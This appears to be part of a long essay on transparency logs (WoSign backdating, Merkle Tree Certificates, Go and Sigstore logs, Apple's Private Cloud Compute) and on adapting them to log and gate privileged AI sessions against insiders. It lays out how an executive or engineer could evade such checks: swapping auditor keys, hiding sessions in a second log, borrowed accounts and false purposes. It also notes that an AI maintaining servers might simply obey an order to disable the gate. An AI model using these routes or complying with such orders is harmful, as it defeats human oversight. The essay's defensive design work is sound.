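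Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the result of its 2016 investigation, describes 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff seemed to issue this type by hand, almost always on Chinese working days and at such regular hours that Mozilla could make out a lunch break. But the start times of these 62 covered all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it much more likely that WoSign had made them in 2016, or in a few cases on 31 December, than that its staff had worked around the clock that Sunday. In July 2016, a researcher experimenting with an issuing tool obtained two new certificates with the same December date.

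Mozilla had proof of backdating for six of the 62 certificates. These six contained SCTs, which a CA must collect before it signs the final certificate, so a certificate can't be older than the SCTs inside it. Their SCTs were 10 to 28 days later than their start dates. Among WoSign's other 892 certificates with SCTs, the gap never exceeded 51 hours. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* gives the example of a certificate for my.xbniao.com with a start date of 20 December and an SCT of 18 January. Mozilla had this proof only because the six were EV certificates, the one kind that CAs then had to log.

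WoSign blamed a software bug for the six and said in its September report that most of the others were ordinary orders from 2015. In November the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, wrote that WoSign had by then admitted backdating 64 certificates.

WoSign had also bought another CA, StartCom, in November 2015, and it denied the purchase when asked. In June 2016 a StartCom certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, appeared in a public log a day after Tyro's old one expired. The new certificate's start date was again 20 December 2015, when StartCom's site was closed for an upgrade. The log could prove less in this case, only that the certificate existed by 8 June. StartCom could still have made it in December, so Mozilla had to argue from the circumstances that it had not. A timestamp added afterwards shows only that a record is at least that old. Showing that the record is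 no older requires putting the timestamp in before the record is complete.

After researchers found a weakness in how WoSign checked control of a site, WoSign listed 72 certificates issued that way. The list left out one customer's certificate, and WoSign then conceded that its system had not recorded the necessary detail. Mozilla also found that WoSign's auditors, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had missed several problems they should have caught.

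Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (October 2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company with a start date after 21 October. That rule relied on start dates, which WoSign had falsified, so Mozilla added that it would permanently remove both companies if anyone discovered more backdating. Its earlier proposal would have let them back only if they put every certificate into at least one Google log and one other log "not controlled by WoSign/StartCom".

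### Logging first and signing afterwards

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the IETF dated July 2026, reverses the order of signing and logging in CT. In CT, a CA signs a certificate and then logs it. In this design, the CA logs the certificate's contents, and its signature on the log makes the certificate valid. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys. Their main motive is size, since signatures that can resist quantum computers are large and this design needs fewer of them.

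Suppose the bank orders one of these certificates:

1. The CA checks that the bank controls its domain name, as it does today.
2. The CA adds an entry to its own log. The entry contains the bank's domain name, the dates and a hash of its public key. Nobody else can add entries.
3. The CA signs the new tree head. By doing so it certifies every entry beneath it.
4. The CA sends the new state of the log to outside parties. A witness checks that the log has only grown, then signs. A mirror does the same but also keeps a copy of the entries.
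5. The CA assembles the certificate from the bank's details, an inclusion proof, its own signature and the outsiders' signatures.
6. Monitors read the log, or a mirror's copy, and look for certificates that nobody ordered.

The signatures in the certificate cover a branch of recent entries, which keeps the proof short and lets one round of signing serve every certificate in the branch. In the draft's estimate, a large CA that makes a new tree head every two seconds puts about 2,500 certificates in each branch.

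The browser hashes the bank's details, uses the inclusion proof to compute the hash of the branch, and checks the signatures on that hash. The signers see a tree that already contains the entry, so the issuer cannot omit it as a CT log operator can, and there is no merge delay. Sites can later obtain a smaller certificate without signatures, for browsers that have already received the hash of the right branch from their maker.

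Each certificate's serial number gives its place in the log:

```
serial number     = log number × 2^48 + position
log 1, position 5 = 281,474,976,710,656 + 5
                  = 281,474,976,710,661
```

Because a certificate's serial number is its entry number in the log, a browser maker can reject a certificate it has never seen. If a CA refuses to show anyone entry 5, the browser maker can block serial number 5, or every number after it.

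### What a dishonest CA could still do

Benjamin and colleagues write that the CA has taken on some of a log operator's responsibilities, and that outside signers must make up for this. They do not expect the CA to run its log honestly. A CA can still certify an impostor, but the browser should reject the certificate unless monitors can see it.

Each outside signer follows a single version of the log, so the CA can't get a signature on a tree that drops or changes an old entry. The CA could still write a false start date, as WoSign did, and the outsiders' signatures in the certificate would not contradict it because the draft omits the time from them. But the entry's position would reveal the false date, since anyone who had kept the tree head from 31 December 2015 could show that the entry was not in that tree. A browser maker could also have enforced the SHA-1 ban by rejecting every SHA-1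 entry after a certain position. The draft does not discuss WoSign, but it recommends cutting off an untrustworthy CA by position.

The CA might send one history to some signers and a different one to others. Monitors can detect this only if they compare the tree heads of all the signers that browsers accept. If a browser accepts a signature from any one of three witnesses, the draft advises monitors to check all three.

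A CA might log a false certificate and then withhold the entry, for example by "feigning an outage". A witness would still sign, because it checks only hashes. Monitors would know that an entry existed at that position but not what it contained, and the false certificate would work until browser makers blocked its number. A mirror must copy the entry before signing, so requiring a mirror's signature prevents this as long as the mirror is honest and stays online.

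Mirrors cost more to run than witnesses and may delay issuance, although Benjamin and colleagues expect them to cost no more than today's CT logs. Each extra signature also makes certificates larger.

The protection also depends on the software that checks the certificate. A CA could sign a branch it never shows to outsiders, and the draft allows software without transparency requirements to accept the CA's signature alone. Chrome will reject a certificate with only the CA's signature because its rules require an outside one. Google's claim in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that with this design "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree" is therefore too strong.

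### Chrome's rule and the trials so far

The browser maker decides how many outside signatures to require. DeBlasio (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a talk with the same title as the draft, listed several options for Chrome. It could require two outside mirrors, or count the CA's public log as one copy and require one outside mirror. It could also rely on Google's own signature, which would make certificates smallest but leave no independent mirrors.

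Chrome has provisionally chosen the CA's signature plus one mirror. DeBlasio (2026) explained in *Welcome to mtcs@* that a different organisation from the CA must run the mirror, so that one organisation's failure can't hide a certificate from monitors. Google has struggled for years to find enough capacity for CT logs because few companies have an incentive to run one, so it expects CAs to run mirrors for each other, at least initially.

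DeBlasio considers the resulting transparency similar to CT's. To hide a certificate that Chrome accepts, a CA would need the help of one dishonest mirror. Under CT it needs the help of two log operators, or one other operator if it runs a recognised log itself. Either way, few parties need to collude, and the protection depends on knowing which organisations share an owner. For most of a year WoSign owned StartCom without disclosing it. If the two had mirrored each other's logs under Chrome's rule, they would have looked like separate organisations and could have hidden certificates together.

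The trials have not yet tested these defences against a dishonest CA. Cloudflare and Chrome began with an experiment on real traffic. Valenta reported in *MTC experiment early results* that it covered 1,000 sites behind Cloudflare's network and half of the users of recent Chrome test versions. The median secure connection took 105 milliseconds, compared with 116 for conventional certificates. But the experiment used only certificates without signatures, so, as DeBlasio noted in a talk, it had no outside witnesses or mirrors. Google's servers checked Cloudflare's log instead, and every new certificate had a conventional one as a backup.

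The next stage is a test closer to the real system, in which Chrome requires both signatures. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited CAs and CT log operators to apply from July 2026 and asked participants to run a mirror that any CA in the test could use. Google planned to check that logs and mirrors were available at least 99% of the time over 30 days, and that entries stayed available for at least 14 days after the certificates expired. Chrome accepts these certificates only if a user turns the test on.

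Google plans to admit the first public issuers in the first quarter of 2027, choosing them from organisations that already run CT logs. Other CAs could join in the third quarter. Cloudflare, which runs CT logs but had not been a public CA, announced in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that it intends to become one. It has applied to four programmes that decide which CAs browsers and operating systems trust, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). By December it was aiming to be ready by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

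### A session that waits for outside signatures

None of these sources applies the design to AI, so this system is an inference from the draft. An AI company would act as the CA and log sessions instead of certificates. The servers that hold the model would run a gate, software that blocks a privileged session until outsiders have signed a tree containing the session's entry.

Suppose the chief executive wants to run 20,000 agents without safeguards on the evening of 9 March. The company has four outside auditors, and each runs a mirror.

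1. The executive and whoever approves the session both sign a request that states exactly what will run and when it will finish.
2. The company stores the request privately. It adds an entry to its log with a broad category, the number of agents and a hash of the request.
3. The company signs the new tree head and sends it to the auditors with the new entry. Each auditor checks that the log has only grown, copies the entry, and signs the tree head with the current time.
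4. The gate checks the inclusion proof and the signatures of at least three auditors. It also checks that the executive is asking for exactly what the signed request describes and that nobody has used this entry before. It then starts the agents.
5. When the session ends, the servers add a closing entry with the number of agents that ran and a hash of the transcripts.

The closing entry is necessary because the transcripts don't exist when the session starts. Outsiders will notice if the closing entry never appears. The company could also log a hash every ten minutes, so that nobody could make it lose the whole evening's record by interrupting the servers.

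The web has no equivalent of the rule against using an entry twice, since a site uses its certificate for every visitor until it expires. Without this rule, the executive could repeat the session every night under one entry.

The signatures should take a few seconds if the auditors' servers respond as quickly as the draft's timetable assumes. That delay would be too long for a search engine, but it would hardly matter to someone setting up an evening's work.

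Once the session has started, the company can't quietly remove its entry or backdate an approval. Suppose a legislative committee asks in September who authorised the session, and the company produces a second approval dated 1 March. If the approval was genuine, its hash should be in the tree that the auditors signed before the agents started. If the hash first appeared on 12 March, or never appeared, the committee knows the company can't prove the date.

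If the gate worked, the auditors' times also show that the session did not begin before then. The same reasoning exposed WoSign's six certificates. If the company logged sessions afterwards, the committee would be in Mozilla's position with the Tyro certificate, knowing that the session had happened by a certain date but having to guess the rest.

Mirrors would preserve only what the company sends them. If the company destroyed the executive's signed request, the auditors would have only its hash. To keep the contents safe, the company would have to give outsiders a copy when the session starts, encrypted with a key that no one could use alone.

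If two of the four auditors are offline, the company will want a way to run urgent work without them. The test rules for Chrome's mirrors allow about seven hours of downtime a month. If the gate opened whenever the auditors were unavailable, an executive could wait for an outage or cause one by cutting the company's connection to them. It would be safer to keep the gate shut and handle emergencies with models that have their safeguards on.

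### The request that never reaches the log

Entries are numbered consecutively as they are logged. If the company withholds an entry, outsiders can see the gap and ask about it, but a session the company never logs leaves no gap.

CT helps somewhat here because anyone who finds an unlogged certificate can usually add it to a log. Mozilla thought Google's web crawler might have logged the Tyro certificate after Tyro started using it. The company's log would accept entries only from the company. It could let employees submit entries too, but an employee who saw an unlogged session would often have only their own account of it to submit. An attacker must show a false certificate to his victim, and that certificate carries the CA's signature, but a list of weaknesses in an election authority's computers is unsigned and need never leave the executive's laptop.

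The gate closes this gap for most employees. An engineer who can use the model but can't change the servers cannot start a session without creating an entry. If the engineer misuses the model, the record will survive any later attempt to delete it. This would be an improvement over DigiNotar, where the intruder controlled the machines that kept the logs.

A chief executive can order people to change the company's servers, including the file that would list the gate's auditors. On the web, Google decides which mirrors' signatures Chrome accepts, and a CA can't alter that list. But someone who can edit the gate's list could replace the auditors' keys with keys he controls, and the gate would then accept his signatures and start the session.

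The executive could also start a second log. The draft allows a CA to do this if a failure damages the first, but warns that a CA might hide entries in a log that monitors don't know about. It therefore recommends that browsers accept only a limited range of log numbers. The company's gate would need the same limit, but the executive could have staff remove it or copy the model to computers that have no gate.

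Each of these needs at least one administrator's help, unless the executive has access himself. If two people had to approve any change to the gate, the executive would have to persuade both, and either might refuse or tell the auditors. But an AI system that maintained the servers might simply follow the order.

Whether the executive can hide a session depends more on when he decides to than on his rank. If he runs it through the gate in March and decides in April to hide it, he is too late, because the auditors have copies that he can't reach. If he decides in February, he can have the gate changed first, and the auditors will go on signing a log that omits his session unless someone outside can stop the servers or see that their software has changed.

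## Go and Sigstore logs and whether an entry is true

A gate can block every session that has no log entry, but a false entry will open it as easily as a true one. Transparency logs of programs and signatures have the same limit. Anyone can confirm that nobody has altered the entries, but "lies can also be recorded in logs", as transparency.dev puts it. Whether somebody catches a lie depends on who can check that kind of entry.

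### One hash for each version of a module

Programmers who use the language Go build on each other's published packages, called modules. An author usually publishes a module on a site such as GitHub and gives each release a version number, but can later attach the same number to different code. Two programmers who download version 1.3.1 a month apart could then get different code.

Go's tools guard against this with a file called go.sum, which stores the hashes of the modules a project uses. The file can't help the first time a project downloads a module, because it has no earlier hash to compare. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed filling this gap with a public server that would work like a single go.sum file for all public modules. Google now runs this server, the Go checksum database, as a transparency log. According to The Go Blog, the go command checks an inclusion proof and a consistency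 proof before it adds a new hash to a project's file. Katie Hockman explained in Go's documentation that programmers can therefore download the code itself from servers they don't trust, because such a server can't swap the code unnoticed.

In each entry, the database's operator commits to a certain hash for a certain version of a module. The operator breaks that commitment by publishing a second entry for the same version with a different hash. Anyone can download the whole log and search for conflicting entries, without knowing the module's author or understanding its code. Andrew Ayer, who found the CrossCert certificates and does not work for Google, writes on agwa.name that he has run a program to do this since 2020.

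The check did not protect people from a fake copy of BoltDB, a database module that 8,367 other Go packages depend on. In November 2021 somebody published the copy as boltdb-go/bolt (the real one is boltdb/bolt), with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on any computer that used it. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how the attacker hid the backdoor. Go's module mirror, the server from which the go command normally downloads code, stored the backdoored version 1.3.1. The attacker then put clean code on GitHub under the same version number. Programmers who inspected GitHub saw nothing wrong, while the go command kept fetching the backdoor from the mirror. This lasted more than three years, until a scanner made by Boychenko's employer, the security company Socket, flagged the module.

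Go's system had worked as its designers intended. The fake module had one hash for version 1.3.1 throughout, so a search for a second hash would have found nothing. The rule that a version never changes normally protects programmers, but here it kept the backdoored code available. Anyone who compared the hash of the clean code on GitHub with the hash of the code Go was delivering would have discovered the swap, but someone would still have had to read the delivered code to find the backdoor.

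### Signatures and rebuilt firmware

Sigstore lets developers sign software with an identity such as an email address. Its log records the identity, a certificate and the signature. An entry is true if the owner of that identity made the signature. An attacker who has taken over a developer's email account could produce an entry that looks the same, and according to transparency.dev only the owner can tell the difference. A site owner reading the certificate logs is in the same position as the developer.

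The log for the USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, records firmware, the software built into a device. Each entry identifies the source code, the tools that turned it into a program, and the hash of the finished program. Anyone can fetch the same source, run the same tools and compare the result with the logged hash. This works only if the tools produce identical output every time, which takes effort. Go's own tools became perfectly reproducible only with version 1.21.0. The Go Blog says of earlier versions that people could have reproduced them with significant effort but "probably no one did".

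The same release can need checking by both its publisher and outsiders. Sigsum's *Claimant model* states that only the publisher can verify that nobody else produced a signed file. The USB Armory log also includes a signature so that the owner of the release keys can spot a release they never made. Outsiders who rebuild the firmware can confirm that it came from the source code, but a backdoor in that code would appear in their copy too.

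Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a guide for log designers, uses an imaginary phone maker to distinguish three problems. If a thief signs an update with the company's stolen key, only the company can tell that it never made that update. If two updates have the same version number, anyone who reads the log can see it. If an update contains malware, a security firm may find it, but reviews are slow and don't cover every version. The guide concludes that an entry deserves confidence only if somebody verifies all the entries and a bad one has consequences.

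### The Claimant Model

According to *Claimant Model In-Depth*, from Google's log software project Trillian, designers of new logs had mostly copied CT, and small differences in who did what could undermine the security they expected. Under the Claimant Model, designers first name who relies on an entry and who can check it. Trillian's *Claimant Model* defines these roles, and Martin Hutchinson of the TrustFabric team presented them in a talk. The last column below comes from Hayden Blauzvern's talk in *The Architecture of Accountability*, which applied the model to a log of website logins.

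| Role | Meaning | Certificate | Website login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | a statement that may be false | "I am authorised to certify this key for this site" | "The log holds every login attempt" |
| Claimant | whoever makes the claim | the CA | the user |
| Believer | whoever acts on it, and would not if they knew it was false | the browser | the website |
| Verifier | whoever can find out whether it is true | the site's owner | the person behind the username |
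| Arbiter | whoever acts on a false claim | the browser maker | online forums and the like |

A website can't distinguish a customer from a thief who has the right password. The customer knows when they logged in, so they can spot the thief's logins, but only if the log includes them. *Accountable Authentication with Privacy Protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes larch, a system in which even an attacker who controls the user's device can't log in without leaving evidence in the log. Logins took between 74 and 150 milliseconds, not counting some preparatory computation.

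The model requires every claim to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would prove it wrong. Blauzvern's example of a claim that fails this requirement is "Vim is better than Emacs", which compares two text editors. The boxes for its verifier and arbiter contain only question marks.

A claim can also have several parts that need different verifiers. In Trillian's example, a claimant hands out a number and claims that it is prime and that nobody else has received it. Anyone can test whether the number is prime, but only someone who can see every number handed out can test whether it is unique.

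The log operator separately claims that it shows everyone the same list and never changes it. Trillian's documentation states that signing a tree head does not mean that the operator vouches for the entries. Hashes and witnesses can establish that an entry has not changed since it was written, but only a verifier can establish that it is true.

### Seven fields in a model-access entry

None of these sources applies the model to privileged access, so the following is an inference. The believer would be the gate that starts the session, and each field of the entry would be a separate part of the claim. Some fields might appear only in the private record.

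| Field | Who could enter it falsely | Who could check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | a thief with the login, or an administrator | the person named | their knowledge of their own sessions; a signature from their key |
| Time | whoever runs the servers | outside auditors | the times at which they signed tree heads |
| Model version | staff who load the model | an auditor with access to the model's files | a hash of those files; proof of what the server loaded |
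| Stated purpose | the user | often nobody; at best a named client | a contract; a receipt for the results |
| Approver | a thief with the approver's key | the approver | the signed request |
| Computing used | whoever runs the meters | an auditor, or the owner of rented computers | bills; power readings |
| Hash of the conversation | whoever controls the recording software | anyone with the transcript, but only for later changes | the transcript; records of outside systems that the agents contacted |

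A signature in the user field shows control of a key, not that a human was present or approved anything, according to Aravind (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July. The draft proposes that systems mark a credential whenever an AI agent operates it and an auditor might otherwise think a person had. Similarly, an approver can confirm that they signed the approver field, but nobody can check whether they read the request first.

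The model version in a log entry resembles firmware, except that outsiders can't rebuild it. Training a frontier model costs far too much to repeat, and a second run would probably not produce identical files. An auditor could hash the company's model files and compare the result with the entry, but the server might have loaded a different model at the time of the logged access. Ruling that out would require something like attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of the software it is running.

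The amount of computing is easier to check because it leaves traces outside the log. An auditor can add up the logged sessions and compare the total with the electricity used or, if the company rents its computers, with the owner's bill. This would also reveal a large session that nobody logged, but only if the meters are precise enough. If the company has 10 million chip-hours a day and its meters are accurate to 1%, the error could be 100,000 chip-hours. A session that occupied 10,000 chips for five hours would use 50,000, so the comparison could miss it.

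A hash of a conversation is only as reliable as the software that recorded the conversation. If a user can edit the transcript before the software hashes it, the log will hold the hash of the edited version, and a committee checking years later will find that the document matches. Records from outside systems might contradict the transcript. For example, if the agents probed a computer at the election authority, that computer's own records could show attempts that the transcript lacks.

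The stated purpose may not be falsifiable. "Security testing" covers nearly anything that agents might do to somebody else's software, so no finding would clearly refute it. Trillian also requires that a reader be able to work out the claim from the signed statement alone, and a two-word purpose doesn't give the reader enough to do that.

In Trillian's model, a believer can act on a claim and leave the checking for later, as browsers do with certificates, or wait until somebody has checked it. A gate could use both approaches. Before a session, it could verify the signatures and compare the model's hash with an approved list, because software can do that in moments. The named user, the client and the power readings would have to be checked afterwards, when the agents may already have finished.

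### A borrowed account and a false purpose

Suppose an engineer called Marta wants to collect weaknesses in the election authority's computers for her own use. She needs a model without safeguards and a log entry that won't expose her.

A user could log in as her colleague Jonas. The user field would then be false, and Jonas could expose it as soon as he saw the entry. *Ticket Transparency* (2019) proposes a public log for a similar problem in single sign-on, where one login service signs a "ticket" that lets a user into many other sites. Under the proposal, a site accepts a ticket only if it is in the log, and users can search the log for tickets issued without their involvement.

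Jonas would need to see every entry in his name, but an ordinary search page can't guarantee that for access logs or for certificates. transparency.dev suggests adding a verifiable map, which would let users check their search results. If Jonas's own AI agents started sessions in his name all day, he might also find it harder to recognise a false entry.

Jonas's word is not conclusive either, because he could have run the session himself and blamed a thief. A signature from a key he keeps in a hardware device would make that story less believable, although somebody could have borrowed the device.

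Marta could instead use her own account and enter "security testing" as the purpose. The user, time, model, amount of computing and hash would all be correct, and only Marta would know that the purpose was false. According to Trillian's documentation, the owner of the key is both claimant and verifier in a log of signatures. The owner can therefore detect a thief's use of the key, but this arrangement doesn't expose false claims by the owner.

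The company could make the lie harder by requiring a purpose that somebody else can contradict, such as "testing the results system for the election authority under contract 114, findings to the authority by 16 March". The authority knows what it ordered, so Marta would have to forge a contract or find a real one. With a real one, she could do the work properly, deliver the findings on time and still keep a copy, because nobody could verify that she hadn't.

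Even so, if somebody used one of those weaknesses on election night, investigators would have her signed statement from March, and she couldn't claim to have been doing something else. Trillian's documentation makes a related argument. Somebody might persuade a claimant to make a bad claim "just this one time" if only one person would see it, but a public claim could set off an investigation. This would probably deter Marta if she were working alone, but it might not deter a person who expected to control the investigators after the election.

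### What the AI designs of 2026 take on trust

Several papers from 2026 propose logs of this kind for AI. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that organisations record approvals, and the reasons for them, in the same tamper-evident ledger as technical events. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix and who authorised it, but that information is often scattered across configuration files and emails. Small programs inside the organisation's own systems would send events to the ledger. The ledger would show that somebody recorded an approval, but it would also record a false approval sent by those systems.

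Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) is more explicit about this limit. Zhang built PunkGo, a program for people who run AI agents on their own computers. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions and adds the action to a Merkle tree. The agent runs commands itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they match any real file. In Zhang's words, it "records what the actor claims", so an agent could run one command and report another.

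Zhang argues that the record is complete, but the argument covers only permitted actions that agents submit within their budget. In one test, PunkGo rejected five of 20 actions because the agent lacked permission, and it did not record them. A company that wanted to catch insiders would need those entries most, since a refused request can be the first sign of a plot. Zhang also excludes anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. As remedies, Zhang suggests secure hardware and publishing the tree heads elsewhere.

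*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks requests to use tools before they run. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. Software turns each request into a signed form that states the task, the tool, the permitted scope and the time. A request that breaks a rule gets no signature and can't run. The rules can establish that a "risk analysis" task may use a certain financial tool, but not that the user is really analysing risk. The paper does not cover insiders, compromised auditors or stolen signing keys.

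Mathematical proofs can also obscure the assumption that submitted entries are true. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, turns each event into a signed record of fixed size, so that a record's length reveals nothing about the event. Kao proves that one record can't stand for two different events unless somebody finds two inputs with the same hash. Kao also proves that nobody can forge a record, where a forgery is a valid record of an event that nobody submitted for signing. If someone submits a description of a session that never happened, the resulting record is valid and doesn't count as a forgery. The proof therefore doesn't support Kao's claim that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions".

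The measured overhead is small. On a desktop computer, PunkGo typically took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds to process an action and handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes. Jamshidi and colleagues tested up to 50,000 requests with three language models. Checking a request took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of the requests that were expired, malformed, repeated or against the rules. Up to 13 in every 1,000 bad requests may have got through, which is a lot for a system that has to stop one determined person.

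PunkGo would struggle to log the actions of the executive's 20,000 agents. If each agent took one action a minute, they would produce 333 actions a second, close to PunkGo's limit. The log would reach 100,000 entries in five minutes, and Zhang had to abandon a test of that size because PunkGo reloads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry. Zhang considers this a fault in the program that better code would fix.

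## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and AI servers with publicly logged software

Anyone with full control of the computer running PunkGo can rewrite its record, so an AI company could rewrite a record kept on its own computers. Apple faced a related problem with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It wanted customers to believe that even its own staff couldn't read those requests. Apple therefore publishes a transparency log of the software on its servers, and each customer's device refuses any server whose software is not in the log.

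### Servers that staff can't log in to

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, explains why ordinary encryption isn't enough to protect questions sent to an AI server. Apple can deliver an iMessage without being able to read it, but an AI server has to read a question to answer it. A cloud company can promise not to keep the question, but outsiders have no general way to check. An engineer who logs in to fix a fault can copy customers' data, and a software update can start recording requests without anyone outside noticing.

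Apple therefore left out the functions that would allow this. PCC servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of logs and performance figures can leave them. The software deletes each request after answering it, and the server encrypts its storage with a key that changes at every restart. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, notes that the deletion still depends on software, because no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read. The customer's privacy therefore depends on which program the server is running.

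### How a phone checks a server

Apple's procedure runs from the building of the software to the moment a phone sends a request:

1. Apple builds a release of the server software and computes hashes of its code. It calls these hashes measurements.
2. Apple adds the measurements to an append-only public log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days at the latest, so that researchers can inspect it and check that it matches.
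3. Apple photographs each new server's components in high resolution and arms a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple watches. Apple then issues a certificate for a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that never releases its keys.
4. When the server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed for that particular server, and it blocks any additions while the server is running.
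5. The server sends the phone its measurements and a public key, with a signature that traces back to its certificate. This signed statement is an attestation.
6. The phone checks the certificate and compares the measurements with the log. If they match a release, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server, or another that has passed the same checks, can open it.

The following four servers, with made-up and shortened hashes, show what the phone can and can't detect:

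| Server | Software | Measurement | In the log? | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | release 12 | 41f7… | yes | sends the request |
| B | release 12, altered to save requests | c09d… | no | sends nothing |
| C | unknown; it copies A's measurement but has no valid certificate | 41f7… | yes | sends nothing |
| D | release 13, which Apple built to save requests | 8be2… | yes | sends the request |

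Server D passes because the phone checks only that Apple has published the software's measurement. Mortensen (2025) writes in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that publishing a program doesn't make it trustworthy, and somebody still has to review it. Reviewers might have to wait up to 90 days for release 13, which is longer than the DigiNotar intruder's certificate for Google went unnoticed.

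Apple also makes it hard to single out one customer. An outside company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without revealing who sent it. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them, an attacker who had taken over one server could read at most one request in 200, and couldn't choose whose requests those were.

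Anonymity also makes a split view harder. Apple writes the log's entries itself and could in principle show one victim a version that contained a special release, but it would first have to recognise the victim's phone.

### Who has inspected it

Four days after the announcement, before Apple had released any code, the security firm Trail of Bits published *PCC* (2024), which called the design excellent on conventional security but warned that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so customers rely on Apple to vouch for its own hardware. It also pointed out that Apple's graphics processors had contained a flaw that let one user of a machine eavesdrop on another's chatbot conversations. Apple's way of spreading requests across servers might make such an attack harder, since the attacker would have to land on the same server as the victim.

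In October 2024 Apple opened PCC to public inspection, after giving outside auditors and selected researchers early access. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Apple also released the source code of some security-critical parts and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers must examine the rest as compiled programs, which is slower than reading source code, and they can't rebuild it from source the way outsiders can rebuild the USB Armory's firmware.

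The researcher Drinor Selmanaj earned $150,000 for a flaw that became public in August 2026. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, an attacker could have written files to a server during startup and redirected data about its AI work to an outside computer. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) adds that the attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. If the flaw was in a logged release, phones would have accepted the server because its measurements would have been correct.

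Apple has also hired an outside auditor, whose June 2026 report covers the year to 30 April. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls over how servers are prepared were effective, but gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services that run on them.

That period ended before PCC's biggest change, which Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* on 8 June 2026. Some requests would go to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of this hardware. For any component that could leak customers' data, it requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's keys could not forge it. A flaw in either vendor's part could still leak data, however, and *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that customers must now trust more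 companies' chips, firmware and supply chains. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025. Mortensen, who sells a comparable service, described Meta's approach as essentially identical to Apple's. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

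### What an attestation proves

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to check in an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match one the checker already trusts, and the statement must include a random number the checker has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement. If all three checks pass, the checker has evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software.

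Bicakci's evidence concerns how the machine started, so an attacker who exploits a bug later may take over the program without changing that measurement. A harmless program can also behave badly with the wrong settings, and the contents page of Apple's security guide, as copied by the site ConductAtlas, lists properties that Apple can configure on a running server.

The evidence can also be trusted only if the chip is secure. Mortensen gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that puts the same easily guessed private key in every chip, which would let an attacker pose as a genuine server. Researchers have found ways to read data out of protected chips without breaking the cryptography, and an attacker with physical possession of a machine has more ways to try.

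Even a perfect attestation only identifies a program; it doesn't show that the program follows any particular rule. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* makes this point about Apple's promise not to learn from customers' images.

### The user who has no reason to refuse

None of these sources discusses insiders who use AI to seize power, so what follows is an inference from them. PCC's log shows which releases Apple has approved, but not who sent a request or why. Apple designed PCC so that Apple wouldn't know these things either. Mortensen notes that this makes billing awkward, because a company that allows each customer 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) must know which customer sent each request. A log of privileged access needs the link between person and request that PCC removes.

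PCC also relies on the user wanting protection. An iPhone refuses to use a server running unlogged software because that server might harm the phone's owner. A chief executive who wants to run 20,000 agents secretly for an evening would prefer a server that keeps no record. If the company put Apple's check on his laptop, he could avoid it by borrowing another one.

Spreading requests across servers doesn't help against him, because he can choose his server and needs only one that doesn't record him.

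The refusal has to come from someone who controls something the session needs. That could be whoever supplies the computers, among others, but attestation is especially well suited to controlling the key that decrypts the model's files. The company could store the files only in encrypted form and split the key among outsiders. They would release it only to a server that attested to running publicly logged software, much as an iPhone sends a request only to such a server. That software would be written to log every privileged session before running it.

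### Software that records every session

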